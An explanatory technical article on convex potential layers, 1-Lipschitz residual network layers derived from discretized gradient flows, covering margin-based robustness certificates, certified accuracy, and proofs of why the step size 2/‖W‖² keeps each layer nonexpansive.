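# Convex potential layers: 1-Lipschitz residual layers from discretized gradient flows

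## What does a 1-Lipschitz network guarantee about its predictions?

A convex potential layer (CPL) is a neural network layer that never increases the distance between two inputs. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. If every layer in a network has this property, the predicted class is guaranteed not to change within a ball around each input, whose radius can be computed from the network's output.

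An image classifier takes a vector x of pixel values, computes a score called a logit for each class, and predicts the class with the largest logit. An adversarial perturbation at level ε is a vector δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that the network misclassifies x + δ. Here ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ.

Ordinary networks are very fragile in this sense. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) took a standard 56-layer image classifier and one small photograph, and changed the photograph in the direction that reduces the top class's lead fastest. The top class's score started 10.2 above the next highest, but the lead was gone after a distance of about 0.07, roughly equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by 18 steps out of 255.

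Many proposed defences against such attacks have later proved vulnerable. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) report in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that one group found weaknesses in many of the defences at a major 2018 conference soon after the accepted papers were announced. A defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against a new one, so some researchers turned to proofs of robustness.

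### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the largest factor by which f can magnify the distance between two inputs. A function with L ≤ 1 is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that two outputs are never further apart than their inputs.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer x ↦ Ax + b is the largest value of ‖Av‖/‖v‖ over nonzero vectors v, because the bias b cancels when two outputs are subtracted. This value is the spectral norm ‖A‖, which equals the largest singular value of A. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3, even if the data rarely vary along the first coordinate.

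Most common activation functions, the nonlinear steps between linear layers, are also 1-Lipschitz. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and so does tanh. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is an exception. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives its constant as about 1.13.

Layers combine by a product rule. If g follows f, then

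‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ Lip(g) ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ Lip(g) Lip(f) ‖x − y‖,

so the constant of a composition is at most the product of its layers' constants. Anyone can therefore bound a whole network by looking at one layer at a time, and a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz at any depth.

The product is only an upper bound, and often a poor one. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the rule gives 4, yet together they change nothing and the true constant is 1. On a small convolutional network with no special training, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a layer-by-layer bound about 40 times larger than the steepest slope they could find in the network. (The steepest slope found is itself an underestimate, so the real slack may be smaller.)

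### The margin certificate

Suppose a classifier's logit function F has Lipschitz constant L. Let c be the predicted class at x, and let the margin m be F_c(x) minus the largest other logit. How large can a perturbation of x be without changing the prediction?

A perturbation of length at most ε moves the whole vector of logits by at most Lε. Pick any rival class j, and write a for the change in the logit of c and b for the change in the logit of j. These are two coordinates of the same movement, so a² + b² ≤ L²ε². The lead of c over j changes by a − b. Since 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)² = (a + b)² cannot be negative, |a − b| is at most √2 · √(a² + b²), which is at most √2·L·ε. The lead can fall by that much and no more. Hence

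if m > √2·L·ε, no perturbation of length ε or less changes the predicted class.

The certified radius is the margin divided by √2·L.

The factor √2 comes from the worst case, in which the top logit drops by Lε/√2 and the rival rises by the same amount. Bounding each logit separately would let both move by the full Lε and so require a lead of 2Lε. That is too pessimistic, because the two changes together have an ℓ2 norm of at most Lε. The factor depends on the norm. Luo and colleagues prove that it is 2^(1 − 1/p) for the ℓp norm, so it is 1 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ∞, the largest-coordinate norm.

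Tsuzuku and colleagues give a slightly sharper form of the guarantee when the last layer is linear. They bound the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers by L′ and replace √2·L with L′ times the distance between the weight vectors of the two competing classes. If those vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, the distance is √2 and the two forms are the same.

For a 1-Lipschitz network, certifying a prediction at radius ε = 36/255 ≈ 0.141 requires a margin of about 0.20, and certifying it at ε = 108/255 ≈ 0.424 requires about 0.60.

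Setting L to 1 does not by itself reduce the certified radius, because the radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the radius stays the same. This is why the margin of 10.2 in the example from Brau and colleagues certified only a small radius, while a 1-Lipschitz network, with a much smaller Lipschitz constant, had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

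A small Lipschitz constant L does not guarantee a large certified radius if the margins are also small, so training has to enlarge the margins. Tsuzuku and colleagues did this by adding √2·L times a target radius to every wrong logit during training, which pushes the network to make the correct logit exceed the others by at least that amount. The median certified radius of their small network rose from 0.012 to 1.02.

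The certificate guarantees only that the prediction does not change near x, so an input that the network confidently misclassifies is also certified. The certified balls of two inputs with different predictions cannot overlap, since a point in both would need two predicted classes. The radii of two such inputs therefore can never add up to more than the distance between them, however well the network is trained.

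### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. At ε = 0 it is ordinary accuracy, and it never increases as ε grows. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) call it verifiable robust accuracy in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, and Meunier and colleagues call it "provable accuracy" in their tables.

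Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly after a search for adversarial perturbations. The search is typically projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball of radius ε around the original input. An input may count as correct only because the search was too weak to find a perturbation that changes the prediction.

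The true robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of length up to ε. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on it, which a better attack can lower. Certified accuracy is a lower bound that holds for every attack of that size, provided that L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

The certified radius can be much smaller than the distance at which attacks succeed. For the small network without special training, Tsuzuku and colleagues found adversarial perturbations at a median distance of 0.97, about eighty times the median radius they could certify. After training for large margins, the distance at which their attack succeeded was typically 1.72 times the certified radius. The remaining gap may come partly from a loose bound and partly from a weak attack, and the ratio alone doesn't show how much each contributes.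 Meunier and colleagues accordingly report certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD separately, and one method's certified figure is not comparable with another's figure under attack.

The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 held back for testing. Meunier and colleagues report certified accuracy at the radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. Later comparisons, such as the one in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025), add a radius of 1 (255/255).

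These distances are small. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 36/255 could change a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values in the image by about two thirds of a step each. A radius of 1 allows a uniform change of about 4.6 steps per value.

### Residual layers and the bound 1 + Lip(F)

Residual layers are much of the reason modern image networks can be so deep. A residual layer computes x + F(x), where F is a small network and a skip connection carries x forward unchanged. Each layer therefore only has to learn a correction to its input, and the training signal passes back through many layers without fading.

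For a certificate, the skip connection is awkward. By the triangle inequality,

‖x + F(x) − y − F(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ (1 + Lip(F)) ‖x − y‖.

Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) derive this bound in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* and multiply it across the layers. If Lip(F) = 1, each layer contributes a factor of 2, so twenty layers give 2²⁰, a little over a million. A certificate at radius 36/255 would then need a margin of about 209,000 instead of 0.20.

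Dividing each layer by its Lipschitz bound restores the constant 1, but the skip connection then no longer preserves its input. For example, the layer (x + F(x))/2 is 1-Lipschitz whenever F is, but it halves the component of the signal in any direction where F contributes nothing. After twenty such layers, almost none of that component is left.

Hu and colleagues point out that the bound is often loose. It is tight only if the change in the branch's output points in the same direction as the change in its input, and two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. This is a good reason to expect slack, but a certificate has to cover the worst pair of inputs, so it cannot rely on how random directions usually behave. Hu and colleagues instead make the branch linear and put the nonlinear steps between the blocks. Then x + F(x) is a single linear map,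 and its spectral norm can be computed directly.

Another approach keeps the nonlinearity in the branch. It starts from the fact that the triangle inequality uses only the size of F, not its direction. For example, the residual layers x + 2·max(x, 0) and x − 2·max(x, 0) on the real line both have branches with Lipschitz constant 2, so both get the bound 3. The first layer does triple distances between positive numbers, but the second equals −|x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1.

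The exact requirement is easy to write down. For two inputs, let u = x − y be their difference and v = F(x) − F(y) the difference between their corrections. The layer does not increase the distance exactly when ‖u + v‖² ≤ ‖u‖², that is, when

−2 u·v ≥ ‖v‖².

The corrections must move the two inputs towards each other, without overshooting so far that they end up further apart than they started. The difficulty is finding a family of branches that meets this condition for every pair of inputs and every setting of the weights, so that training can adjust the weights freely and the skip connection can stay at full strength. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) remark in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that the constant 1 + Lip(F) is hard to improve on for a generic F, but suitable assumptions on the form of F bring it down to 1.

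The convex potential layer maps an input x to x − (2/‖W‖²) W σ(Wᵀx + b). Throughout this article, W is a d × k matrix, where d is the dimension of x and k is the number of neurons. Each column of W is the weight vector of one neuron, so Wᵀx lists the inner products of x with the k weight vectors. The vector b holds the k biases, and the activation σ acts on each entry separately.

Meunier and colleagues use the transpose, a k × d matrix with the neurons as rows, so their branch is Wᵀσ(Wx + b). Brau and colleagues use both conventions in one table. A matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm, so the factor 2/‖W‖² is the same in either convention.

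## How does a gradient flow on a convex potential become a network layer?

Meunier and colleagues found their family of branches by treating a residual network as a differential equation. They first posted the work in October 2021 as *Scalable Lipschitz Residual Networks with Convex Potential Flows* and presented it under its present title at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022.

A residual layer x + hF(x), with h > 0, is one explicit Euler step for the differential equation dx/dt = F(x). The step approximates the solution's curved path by a straight move of duration h at velocity F(x). A deep residual network takes many such steps, with a new F at each layer, so depth corresponds to time. Haber and Ruthotto (2017) used this view in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* to study how a small change in the input grows with depth. They sent three points of the plane through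 ten identical tanh layers with h = 0.1. A weight matrix with both eigenvalues equal to 2 drove the points apart, and one with both equal to −2 pulled them towards the origin. An antisymmetric matrix rotated them around the origin at roughly constant distances from one another.

This suggests designing a layer by choosing a differential equation whose solutions never move farther apart, then choosing a step that keeps this property. The choice of step matters because a straight move can overshoot where the curved path would not.

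### The continuous flow never separates two trajectories

Meunier and colleagues start from the equation

dx/dt = −∇f(x) + Ax,

where f is a convex function and A is a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Take two solutions x(t) and z(t), let u = x − z be the difference between them, and write F for the right-hand side. The squared distance changes at the rate

d/dt ‖u‖² = 2 u·(F(x) − F(z)).

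Let J be the Jacobian of F, the matrix of its partial derivatives. Adding up the changes in F along the straight line from z to x gives

d/dt ‖u‖² = 2 ∫₀¹ u·J(z + su)u ds.

Every square matrix J is the sum of a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and a skew-symmetric part K = (J − Jᵀ)/2. The skew part contributes nothing to the integral because u·Ku = Kᵀu·u = −u·Ku, so u·Ku = 0. It moves the difference u only at right angles to itself, which turns u without changing its length.

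For this flow, J = −∇²f + A. The Hessian ∇²f (the matrix of second derivatives) is symmetric, so S = −∇²f. Because f is convex, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so the integral is never positive and the distance between the two solutions never grows.

Grönwall's lemma turns this kind of inequality into an explicit bound. If a quantity g satisfies dg/dt ≤ cg, then g(t) ≤ g(0)e^(ct). Suppose that the eigenvalues of S always lie between μ and λ. Then 2μ‖u‖² ≤ d/dt ‖u‖² ≤ 2λ‖u‖², and the lemma gives

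e^(μt) ‖u(0)‖ ≤ ‖u(t)‖ ≤ e^(λt) ‖u(0)‖.

If f is convex, we can take λ = 0, so the flow over any length of time is a 1-Lipschitz map. The argument applies at each instant separately, so it still holds if f and A change over time, as a network's weights do from layer to layer.

The proof also works without second derivatives, which the potentials behind ReLU layers lack at some points. A convex function lies above its tangents, so f(z) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(z − x), and the same holds with x and z exchanged. Adding the two inequalities gives (∇f(x) − ∇f(z))·(x − z) ≥ 0, and the skew part again drops out. Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues (2023) point out in *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* that the converse also holds. If a flow never increases the distance between two solutions, then (x − z)·(F(x) − F(z)) ≤ 0 for every pair of points.

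Haber and Ruthotto's earlier, weaker criterion requires that the eigenvalues of J itself have no positive real part and that the weights change slowly with depth. This limits growth in the long run, but distances can still grow for a while. For example, the linear flow whose matrix has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1) has both eigenvalues equal to −1, yet by time t = 1 it has magnified some distances by a factor of about 3.7. The symmetric part of the matrix has an eigenvalue of 4, so some distances grow at first.

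The skew part is a fixed matrix times x because, as Meunier and colleagues show, a smooth function whose Jacobian is skew-symmetric everywhere has zero second derivatives, so it must be linear up to a constant. Their equation leaves out some flows that never move solutions apart. For example, the velocity field (−x₁ + ½ sin x₂, −x₂) pulls every pair of points together, but the skew part of its Jacobian varies from place to place, so the field can't be written as −∇f(x) + Ax. Meunier and colleagues leave other ways of parametrizing such flows as an open challenge.

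### From an activation function to a potential

To get a trainable layer, one needs a convex f with adjustable weights and a gradient that is cheap to compute. Meunier and colleagues use

f(x) = φ(w₁ᵀx + b₁) + … + φ(wₖᵀx + bₖ),

where φ is a convex function of one variable and w₁, …, wₖ are the columns of W. Each term is a convex function of a number that depends linearly on x, up to a constant, so each term is convex in x, and so is the sum. This is a small case of an input-convex neural network, a network whose output is a convex function of its input. The weights and biases can take any values.

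By the chain rule, the i-th term has gradient φ′(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ) wᵢ. Writing σ for φ′ and adding up the terms gives

∇f(x) = W σ(Wᵀx + b).

An ordinary residual branch W₂σ(W₁x + b) has two independent weight matrices. In a convex potential layer, the second is the transpose of the first, so neuron i computes its activation from wᵢᵀx + bᵢ and moves x along the same vector wᵢ.

Now suppose that σ is 1-Lipschitz. Then

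‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖σ(Wᵀx + b) − σ(Wᵀy + b)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖Wᵀ(x − y)‖ ≤ ‖W‖² ‖x − y‖.

So the gradient is ‖W‖²-Lipschitz, which is what it means for f to be ‖W‖²-smooth.

In practice people choose an activation function σ without writing down a potential. This works for any non-decreasing, 1-Lipschitz σ, because the integral of σ from 0 to t is a convex function φ(t) with derivative σ, so the construction above applies. Sherry and colleagues prove this for activations with any Lipschitz constant L, in which case f is L‖W‖²-smooth. For ReLU, φ(t) is ½ max(t, 0)², for tanh it is log(cosh t), and for the identity it is t²/2.

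σ needs to be both 1-Lipschitz and nondecreasing. The absolute value is 1-Lipschitz, but it decreases for negative numbers, so its integral is not convex. In one dimension, with W = 1 and b = 0, it would give the layer x − 2|x|, which equals 3x for negative x and so triples distances there. GELU fails both conditions because its slope exceeds 1 for some positive inputs and is negative for some negative inputs.

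### The Euler step

One explicit Euler step of length h along −∇f is x − hWσ(Wᵀx + b). For a convex, L-smooth f, this map is 1-Lipschitz whenever h is at most 2/L, because gradients of such functions satisfy a stronger inequality than the one used above. Here L = ‖W‖², and the longest safe step gives the convex potential layer

x − (2/‖W‖²) W σ(Wᵀx + b).

A layer with one ReLU neuron in the plane, with w = (3, 4) and no bias, has ‖W‖² = 25. At x = (1, 1) the neuron computes 3 + 4 = 7, so the gradient is (21, 28), and the layer subtracts 2/25 of it to give (−0.68, −1.24). At x = (−1, 0) the neuron computes −3, which ReLU turns into 0, so the layer leaves the point unchanged. The distance between the two points falls from about 2.24 to about 1.28.

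The layer approximates the flow poorly. In one dimension, let f(x) = ½Lx². The exact flow over a time of 2/L multiplies x by e⁻², about 0.14, while an Euler step of that size gives x − 2x = −x. A step of 3/L would give −2x, which doubles distances even though the flow shrinks them. The flow of a convex, L-smooth f also never merges two points, because Grönwall's lemma implies that their distance at time t is at least e^(−Lt) times the initial distance. In contrast, the ReLU layer with W = 1 and b = 0 computes −|x|, which maps both 1 and −1 to −1. The differential equation therefore explains where the layer's formula comes from, but the 1-Lipschitz guarantee has to be proved from the discrete step.

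### Why the skew part needs a different step

The layer uses only the gradient part of the equation, with A = 0. Suppose instead that f = 0, so the equation is dx/dt = Ax. Its exact solutions keep all distances constant. An explicit Euler step of length 1 multiplies the difference u between two points by I + A, and since u·Au = 0,

‖(I + A)u‖² = ‖u‖² + 2u·Au + ‖Au‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖Au‖².

The step increases every distance, except where Au = 0. A shorter step reduces this growth but doesn't eliminate it, because a solution moves along a circle or a similar curve, and a straight step along a tangent ends outside that curve. In *Structure preserving deep learning*, Celledoni, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2020) state more generally that explicit Euler is unstable at any step size for linear systems with eigenvalues on the imaginary axis. The nonzero eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix all lie on that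 axis.

The implicit Euler step uses the velocity at the end of the move instead of the start, so the new point x′ solves x′ = x + Ax′, or x′ = (I − A)⁻¹x. Since x = (I − A)x′, the calculation above gives ‖x‖² = ‖x′‖² + ‖Ax′‖², so x′ is never longer than x. Celledoni and colleagues also list implicit Euler among the methods that keep contracting flows contracting at any step size. An implicit Euler layer would therefore be 1-Lipschitz, but it would lose part of the signal at every step. Meunier and colleagues reject the method because they say it increases norms, which is incorrect, but they are right that it does not preserve norms, as they wanted their step to do.

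They chose the midpoint rule, which uses the velocity halfway between the two points:

x′ = x + A(x + x′)/2.

Let m = (x + x′)/2. Then x′ − x = Am, and so ‖x′‖² − ‖x‖² = (x′ − x)·(x′ + x) = 2Am·m = 0. Every length stays the same. Solving for x′ gives

x′ = (I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2)x,

and the matrix in front of x is the Cayley transform of A/2. Trockman and Kolter (2021) had already used the Cayley transform to build convolutions that preserve distances.

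A layer can also follow the flow exactly for a time of 1, which gives x′ = e^A x, where e^A = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … is the matrix exponential. Because A is skew-symmetric, the transpose of e^A is e^(−A), which is also its inverse, so e^A preserves every length. In Skew Orthogonal Convolutions, Singla and Feizi (2021) make a convolution skew-symmetric and approximate its exponential with the first terms of the series.

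The table compares the four steps when A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), for which the exact flow rotates the plane at one radian per unit of time.

| Step | New point | Factor on distances | Factor after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | (I + A)x | 1.41 | 1,024 |
| Implicit Euler | (I − A)⁻¹x | 0.71 | 0.001 |
| Midpoint (Cayley) | (I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2)x | 1 | 1 |
| Exact flow (exponential) | e^A x | 1 | 1 |

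The midpoint step turns the plane by about 53 degrees instead of the exact 57, but this error is harmless because the layer only needs to be 1-Lipschitz, not to simulate the flow accurately. Truncating the series for the matrix exponential, however, loses the exact guarantee. With the same A, keeping two terms gives the explicit Euler step, which multiplies lengths by 1.41. Keeping three terms gives a factor of 1.12, and keeping four gives 0.97.

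Meunier and colleagues recover the Cayley and exponential layers as discretizations with f = 0, and obtain their own layer by setting A = 0.

### The implicit step on the potential

An implicit Euler step also works for the gradient part. The new point x′ solves x′ = x − ∇f(x′), which says that the gradient of ½‖y − x‖² + f(y) vanishes at y = x′. This function of y is strongly convex, so it has exactly one minimum, and

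x′ = the y that minimizes ½‖y − x‖² + f(y).

The map from x to x′ is the proximal operator of f, a standard tool in convex optimization. It moves x towards lower values of f, with a penalty on the distance moved.

The proximal operator is 1-Lipschitz for every convex f. Take two inputs x and z with outputs x′ and z′, and let g = ∇f(x′) − ∇f(z′). Since x = x′ + ∇f(x′), and likewise for z,

‖x − z‖² = ‖x′ − z′‖² + 2(x′ − z′)·g + ‖g‖² ≥ ‖x′ − z′‖²,

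because convexity makes the middle term non-negative. The proof does not use a smoothness constant, so there is no spectral norm to compute and no limit on the step size. Even f without a gradient is allowed. For instance, ReLU is itself a proximal operator, as Zhang and Schaeffer (2018), in *Forward Stability of ResNet and Its Variants*, note. Its f is zero on vectors with no negative entries and infinite everywhere else.

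Meunier and colleagues dropped this version because they judged it neither efficient nor scalable. The new point appears on both sides of x′ = x − Wσ(Wᵀx′ + b), so each layer would have to solve a minimization problem for every input, in training and in use. Sherry and colleagues add that the problem gets harder as the condition number of W (the ratio between its largest and smallest singular values) grows. The problem is easy for special matrices, such as some with orthogonal columns, but it is hard to restrict convolutions to such matrices. The explicit step needs only one multiplication by W, one by Wᵀ, and an estimate of ‖W‖.

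There may be another reason to prefer the explicit step. If W is square and orthogonal and σ is ReLU, an implicit step of length h has the closed form

x′ = x − (h/(1 + h)) W σ(Wᵀx + b).

This is an explicit step whose length is always below 1, whereas the convex potential layer for the same W has length 2. Along each direction wᵢ, the implicit step can bring a point close to the hyperplane wᵢᵀx + bᵢ = 0 but never across it. The convex potential layer reflects the point across the hyperplane and preserves its distance from it, so it discards less of the signal.

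### Earlier and parallel uses of the same form

The branch −Wσ(Wᵀx + b) is older than the convex potential layer. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (Chang et al., 2017) splits the features into two halves and updates each half by applying a branch of the form Wσ(Wᵀx + b) to the other. The network was designed to be reversible, which saves memory in training.

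Ruthotto and Haber (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Motivated by Partial Differential Equations*, used the branch with its minus sign in an ordinary residual layer. If σ is the identity and Wᵀ computes spatial differences between neighbouring pixels, the flow is the heat equation, which smooths an image. The heat equation is a parabolic equation, so they called the network parabolic. They proved that the continuous flow never moves two inputs farther apart when σ is non-decreasing, and they noted that the discrete network needs a small enough step. In their experiments, however, they fixed the step at 1 and only kept each weight between −1 and 1, which does not guarantee that the step is small enough. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with nine weights of 1 multiplies a uniform image by 9, so its squared spectral norm is 81 and the longest safe step is 2/81. The network reached 77.0% accuracy on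 STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, against 78.3% for a reversible network they also tested.

Zhang and Schaeffer's ResNet-S is the closest earlier design to the convex potential layer. Each of its residual layers computes σ(x − Wσ(Wᵀx + b) + c), where σ is the ReLU and b and c are biases. They proved that the network's sensitivity to its input does not depend on the number of residual layers if ‖W‖ ≤ √2 in each of them. The convex potential layer has the same limit when its step is 1, because its step can be at most 2/‖W‖². But in training they only penalized large weights, which makes a large ‖W‖ less likely without ruling it out. With 38 layers, the network reached about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which fell to about 60% under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Zhang and Schaeffer computed no certified radii.

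Two years later, Celledoni and colleagues proved that the same flow is contractive for every activation with slopes between 0 and 1. They also gave a general limit on the step size of explicit methods, but did not turn it into a condition on a layer's weights. Meunier and colleagues put the division by ‖W‖² inside the layer, so W can change freely during training and the layer stays 1-Lipschitz as long as the computed norm is accurate. They also used the result for certificates.

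In *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks*, Celledoni, Murari and colleagues (2022) derive the same layer with the same limit on h, then alternate it with layers that expand distances, keeping each pair of layers 1-Lipschitz. This requires the gradient layers to contract strictly, so they use orthogonal weight matrices and an activation with a slope of ½ for negative inputs. A gradient step of length ½ then multiplies distances by at most 0.87, which leaves room for an expanding step of length about 0.15. They ran 100 trials of each design with ten layers on a toy problem with points in the plane. Median accuracy was 97.3% for the contracting layers alone and 98% for the mixture. The mixture needed a total step length of 1.84, compared with 19.82 for the contracting layers alone.

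Sherry and colleagues keep the step length h fixed and let the weights grow. When h‖W‖² exceeds 2, they split the step into enough equal steps, all with the same weights, to bring this value down to at most 2 for each. If h‖W‖² reaches 5, for example, one layer becomes three. The network therefore gets deeper during training while its number of weights stays the same, and the shorter steps follow the underlying flow more closely than a single long step would.

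## Why is the step size 2/‖W‖², and what changes at other step sizes?

If f is convex and L-smooth, then x − h∇f(x) is 1-Lipschitz for every h from 0 to 2/L. In the convex potential layer, f is the layer's potential and L = ‖W‖², so the step size 2/‖W‖² is the largest in this range.

### Proof by expanding the square

Take two inputs x and y, and let u = x − y and g = ∇f(x) − ∇f(y). The step turns the difference u into u − hg, and

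‖u − hg‖² = ‖u‖² − 2h u·g + h²‖g‖².

The term −2h u·g brings the points together, while h²‖g‖² is the overshoot, which dominates at long steps. Convexity gives u·g ≥ 0, but a bound of zero leaves nothing to set against the overshoot. The proof needs a lower bound on u·g that grows with ‖g‖²:

u·g ≥ (1/L)‖g‖².

This property is cocoercivity. In one dimension it means that the slope of ∇f between any two points lies between 0 and L, because with g = su the inequality becomes su² ≥ s²u²/L, which holds exactly when 0 ≤ s ≤ L. In higher dimensions g can point in a different direction from u, and the inequality limits the angle between them. The larger g is relative to u, the smaller that angle must be.

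The Baillon–Haddad theorem, from 1977, states that the gradient of every convex, L-smooth function is cocoercive in this sense. Substituting the inequality into the expanded square gives

‖u − hg‖² ≤ ‖u‖² − h(2/L − h)‖g‖².

For h between 0 and 2/L, the subtracted term is never negative, so the distance never grows. Meunier and colleagues prove their bound the same way.

### Why the gradient is cocoercive

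*The Baillon-Haddad Theorem Revisited* (Bauschke and Combettes, 2009) gives a short proof of the theorem using proximal operators. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) has an exercise on a more elementary proof, which bounds f from above and below.

The upper bound comes from smoothness. For any z,

f(z) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(z − x) + (L/2)‖z − x‖².

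This holds because the gap between f(z) and the tangent at x is the integral of (∇f(x + t(z − x)) − ∇f(x))·(z − x) over t from 0 to 1, and the integrand is at most Lt‖z − x‖². The lower bound comes from convexity, since f lies above its tangent at y:

f(z) ≥ f(y) + ∇f(y)·(z − y).

Now choose z = x − g/L. Combining the two bounds at this point and collecting terms gives

f(y) + ∇f(y)·(x − y) ≤ f(x) − ‖g‖²/(2L).

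The same inequality holds with x and y exchanged. Adding the two versions cancels the values of f and leaves u·g ≥ ‖g‖²/L.

For the layer itself there is a shortcut that does not need the theorem. Let p = Wᵀu be the difference between the neurons' inputs and s = σ(Wᵀx + b) − σ(Wᵀy + b) the difference between their outputs, so that g = Ws. Because σ is non-decreasing and 1-Lipschitz, each sᵢ has the same sign as pᵢ (or is zero) and is no larger in size, so pᵢsᵢ ≥ sᵢ². Therefore

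u·g = p·s ≥ ‖s‖² ≥ ‖Ws‖²/‖W‖² = ‖g‖²/‖W‖².

### What goes wrong without convexity

The proof of the theorem uses convexity once, for the lower bound. Without convexity, the step can expand distances for every positive h. For example, f(x) = −½‖x‖² is 1-smooth because its gradient, −x, is 1-Lipschitz, but the step is x + hx = (1 + h)x, which expands every distance. Bauschke and Combettes use this gradient map, x ↦ −x, to show that a Lipschitz map need not be cocoercive.

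The step is 1-Lipschitz only if f is convex everywhere. If the Hessian of f has an eigenvalue −μ < 0 at some point, the step stretches small distances around that point by a factor of 1 + hμ in one direction. A smaller step size h > 0 reduces this stretching but doesn't eliminate it.

It also matters that the velocity comes from a potential. A skew-symmetric field Ax satisfies u·g ≥ 0, since u·Au = 0. But it is not cocoercive unless A = 0, so nothing offsets the overshoot of an explicit Euler step.

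### Proof through the Jacobian

The bound also follows from the layer's Jacobian. Where σ is differentiable, the Jacobian of x − hWσ(Wᵀx + b) is

J = I − h W D Wᵀ,

where D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry dᵢ is the slope of σ at wᵢᵀx + bᵢ. These slopes lie between 0 and 1. For ReLU, dᵢ is 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off. For any vector v,

v·WDWᵀv = d₁(w₁·v)² + … + dₖ(wₖ·v)²,

which is at least 0 and at most ‖Wᵀv‖² ≤ ‖W‖²‖v‖². The eigenvalues of WDWᵀ therefore lie between 0 and ‖W‖², and those of J lie between 1 − h‖W‖² and 1. This range fits inside [−1, 1] exactly when h ≤ 2/‖W‖². Since J is symmetric, its spectral norm is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, so within this limit J lengthens no vector.

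The argument also covers ReLU, which has no derivative at 0, because average slopes can replace derivatives. For a given pair of layer inputs, let dᵢ be the average slope sᵢ/pᵢ of σ between neuron i's two inputs, or 0 if pᵢ = 0, and let D be the diagonal matrix with entries dᵢ. Then u − hg = (I − hWDWᵀ)u exactly, and the eigenvalue bound applies to this matrix too. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), the neuron's inputs were 7 and −3 and its outputs were 7 and 0, so the average slope is 7/10 = 0.7.

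With ReLU, for every W, a step h larger than 2/‖W‖² makes the layer fail to be 1-Lipschitz for some choice of biases. Large positive biases activate every neuron around any chosen input, so the Jacobian there is J = I − hWWᵀ. One of its eigenvalues is 1 − h‖W‖², which is below −1 when h > 2/‖W‖². Any larger safe step must therefore depend on b.

For particular weights and biases, a step larger than 2/‖W‖² may still keep the layer 1-Lipschitz. Take two neurons on the real line with weights 1 and −1 and no biases. Then ‖W‖² = 2, so the formula gives h = 1. Since max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) = x, the layer computes x − hx, which is 1-Lipschitz up to h = 2. At h = 1, it sends every input to 0.

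### One ReLU neuron at different step sizes

For one ReLU neuron with W = 1 and b = 0, the smoothness constant is L = 1 and the layer is x − h·max(x, 0). It leaves negative numbers unchanged and multiplies positive numbers by 1 − h. The table shows where the layer sends the points 1 and 2, next to the property that holds for every convex, L-smooth potential.

| Step h | Slope for x > 0 | Images of 1 and 2 | For any convex, L-smooth f |
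|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | h < 1/L: invertible |
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | h = 1/L: firmly nonexpansive |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 and −1 | h < 2/L: averaged |
| 2 | −1 | −1 and −2 | h = 2/L: 1-Lipschitz, can reflect |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 and −3 | h > 2/L: no guarantee |

At h = 2 the layer equals −|x|, which leaves the negative half of the line fixed and reflects the positive half onto it. At h = 2.5 the slope is −1.5 for positive x, so the layer maps 1 and 2 to points 1.5 apart. This stretching can compound with depth. If the next layer has weight −1, it stretches negative numbers by the same factor, and twenty layers with weights alternating between 1 and −1 multiply some distances by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

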